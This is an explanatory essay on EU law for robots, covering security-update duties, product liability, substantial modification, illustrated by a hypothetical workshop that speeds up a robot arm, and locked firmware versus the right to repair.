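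From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of new products to deal with security flaws for as long as they expect the product to be in use, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after release, or until the end of the support period if that is later. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new features. A factory could then fix a security flaw in a robot without also accepting a new way of planning movements, and would have less to retest.

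Five years is short for a factory arm that may work for fifteen. The manufacturer is supposed to choose a longer period then, but it also estimates how long the arm will last. American law instead sets a fixed period for cars, requiring manufacturers to repair safety defects free of charge until 15 years after the first sale.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties already apply, including to products sold before the act took effect. A manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours, and submit a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These reports should eventually give authorities a better count of attacks on robots than the public record does, but they will miss attacks that manufacturers never hear about.

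### Who pays for harm

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without requiring the victim to prove that anyone was careless. Someone harmed by a learning machine therefore does not have to show that an engineer should have foreseen the movement that caused the harm. The new directive treats software as a product, so the developer of a robot's control program can be liable as well as the company that built the robot.

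Manufacturers can no longer avoid liability by arguing that a product was safe when they sold it if the defect came from a software update under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others or puts it into service becomes liable as its manufacturer, except for defects in parts that the modification did not affect.

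A court will presume that a product was defective if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if the company refuses to disclose evidence as ordered. A manufacturer that leaves out a legally required log could therefore lose a case that the log might have helped it win.

The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, but not to property used only for work. It also excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a business. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for harm the product causes.

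### A workshop speeds up its robot arm

Suppose a furniture workshop in the EU buys a new robot arm in March 2027. The arm's safety controller limits its speed to 250 millimetres per second, and a light curtain stops the arm when someone reaches through. In June, the workshop installs a neural network from another company and raises the limit to 1 metre per second so that the network can move the arm faster. At the new limit, the arm has 16 times as much kinetic energy as at the old one, because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed.

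The first step is to check the manufacturer's instructions. If they allow speeds of up to 1 metre per second with suitable protection, the manufacturer foresaw the change, so it is not a substantial modification.

The arm also takes longer to stop, perhaps 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2. Someone approaching at 1.6 metres per second would cover 80 centimetres in that time, compared with 32 before, so the light curtain is now too close to the arm. The workshop could protect people in several ways, and the legal result depends on which it chooses:

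| The workshop's solution | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Moves the existing light curtain back 48 centimetres | Probably not, because it adds no protective device |
| Puts up a plain fence with no connection to the controls | Probably not, because the safety control system stays the same |
| Adds a laser scanner and reprograms the safety controller to use it | Yes |
| Reinforces the base so that the faster arm cannot tip over | Yes |

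The danger from the arm is the same in each case. The regulation's preamble describes a modification as substantial when it requires "new significant protective measures", which might include a fence, but the binding definition is narrower. The Commission's guide is meant to cover substantial modification, but the chapters published by November 2026 did not.

If the workshop adds the scanner, it becomes the arm's manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. It has to assess the risks of the faster arm, prepare the technical documents, apply a CE mark, and keep the documents for ten years. The exemption for private users does not apply to businesses. If the workshop puts up the fence instead, it probably avoids these duties, but as an employer it must still give its workers safe equipment.

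The workshop does not become a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, because that act covers people who modify a product and then supply it to others. The AI requirements for machinery will not yet have taken effect. Even after they do, they may not cover the new network, since AI intended only to optimise performance does not fulfil a safety function, according to the European Union's amendment. The arm's records should show both the new network and the changed limit.

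In August, the arm breaks a worker's wrist. If the modification was substantial, the worker can probably claim against the workshop as the manufacturer, though national rules on workplace accidents may provide a different way to seek compensation. The company that sold the network may also be liable if the network was defective. The original manufacturer will cite the log and argue that its arm was safe at 250 millimetres per second. That defence would fail if the injury was unrelated to the speed, for example because a brake was faulty when the arm left the factory.

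If the workshop had chosen the fence, the worker could still sue the makers of the arm and the network, but would find it harder to have the workshop treated as a manufacturer. Choosing a cheaper guard could change who pays damages, even though the same people made the same decision about speed.

### Whether responsibility always lies with people

All these laws place duties on people and companies, never on the robot. In *Principles of robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) defended this approach in five rules that a British group drafted in 2010. They objected that Asimov's laws tell robots how to behave as if they were people, when the law should bind those who design and use robots. They considered robots tools and held that one or more humans are always responsible when a robot breaks the law. They did not assume that the designer is always responsible, because users can make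 robots do things that designers did not foresee. In their view, both may share the blame when a design fault and a user's modification together cause an accident.

Vanderelst and Winfield relied on the same argument when they called for legislation. They wrote that society needs ethical roboticists at least as much as ethical robots. Winfield helped to write the principles, and the 2016 paper repeats their wording almost exactly, so this is not independent support for them.

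If the law held the robot responsible, a company could avoid liability for its own decisions by blaming a machine that has no money and cannot be deterred. Holding humans responsible avoids this problem, but saying that some human is responsible does not identify that person or ensure that they can repair the machine or pay for the harm.

Anonymous modifiers are hard to trace. Someone can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy under a false name, and a thousand robot owners may then install it. Boden and colleagues suggested a register of robots, like the British register that records the keeper of every car. This would help an injured person find the owner who installed the model, but not the person who altered it. The Product Liability Directive helps when an intruder exploits a security defect, since the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the victim just because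 the intruder also contributed to the harm.

If a manufacturer outside the EU goes bankrupt, a victim can seek compensation from the importer, and in some cases from a distributor. Governments may set up funds for victims who can find nobody able to pay, but the directive does not require them to. A company that closes and can no longer meet its duties under the Cyber Resilience Act must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers, but the warning does not provide security updates. Updates are harder to replace than compensation because the importer may have neither the source code nor the key needed for the robots to accept an update. Authorities can see source code to check compliance, but not to maintain abandoned robots.

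Even companies that are easy to find can break rules that are weakly enforced. Volkswagen, a famous company in a heavily regulated industry, cheated on emissions tests for about six years. In a hypothetical case, a workshop that modifies a robot would pay €15,000 for a new assessment, the fine for skipping it is €50,000, and inspectors visit one workshop in a hundred each year. The expected fine is €500 a year, so it would take 30 years to equal the cost of the assessment. In practice, most machines do not need an outside assessor, and no authority examines every modified robot. Liability gives the workshop another reason to comply only if it expects an accident and can't leave the cost to an insurer.

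These points weaken the conclusion that legislation can do what engineering cannot, though they give no reason to hold robots responsible instead. Laws can require companies to build in locks and logs and to compensate victims, but assigning legal responsibility does not change how fast a robot with an altered speed limit moves.

### Locked firmware and the right to repair

Locking a robot so that it accepts only signed software hinders intruders, but it also hinders owners who want to repair the robot, install a cheaper spare part or keep using it after the manufacturer has gone out of business.

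The EU's directive on the right to repair, which has applied since 31 July 2026, forbids manufacturers from using software or hardware to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason. It covers only listed products, which include washing machines and phones but not industrial robots. American copyright law generally forbids bypassing digital locks on software, but officials grant exemptions every three years. The exemptions adopted in 2024 cover repairs to many consumer devices and good-faith security research, but they may not cover a workshop repairing an industrial robot.

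Research deserves particular protection because outsiders found many of the known flaws in robots, including those in Unitree's humanoids and Shark's vacuum cleaners. Independent researchers also produced the measurements that led to Volkswagen's exposure. A lock that outsiders may not examine protects the manufacturer's safety limits but also hides its mistakes. Boden and colleagues strongly favoured open-source software, but worried about what would happen when unskilled hackers could apply ready-made programs to machines that move.

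The Machinery Regulation leaves unclear whether researchers who modify a robot take on the manufacturer's duties. It excludes machines specially built for temporary use in research laboratories, but this exclusion does not cover a commercial robot that a security company buys for testing. An amateur who alters a robot at home is exempt from those duties, but a professional who makes the same alteration may not be. The Commission could sensibly state in its guide that researchers do not take on these duties if they keep the modified robot away from the public and never return it to ordinary use.

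Manufacturers can meet the regulation's requirements without locking everything. The strictest protection applies to software and data that the machine needs for safety, and the rule about recording "legitimate" interventions implies that some people will have good reasons to make changes. A manufacturer could lock the safety controller and let owners replace the motion-planning software, with a permanent record of each replacement. This would work well for a robot arm in a fenced area, where the safety controller can stop every dangerous movement. It would work less well for a household robot that carries knives or hot water, because limiting its speed and force is not enough to make it safe.

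Owners also need a way to repair the locked part if the manufacturer closes. The company could deposit its source code and signing keys with an independent organisation, which would release them to a qualified repairer after a bankruptcy. Thieves could then steal the keys from that organisation too, so the company should divide them among several holders. A repairer who changed the robot's safety software might legally become its manufacturer, and would need insurance before taking on the work.
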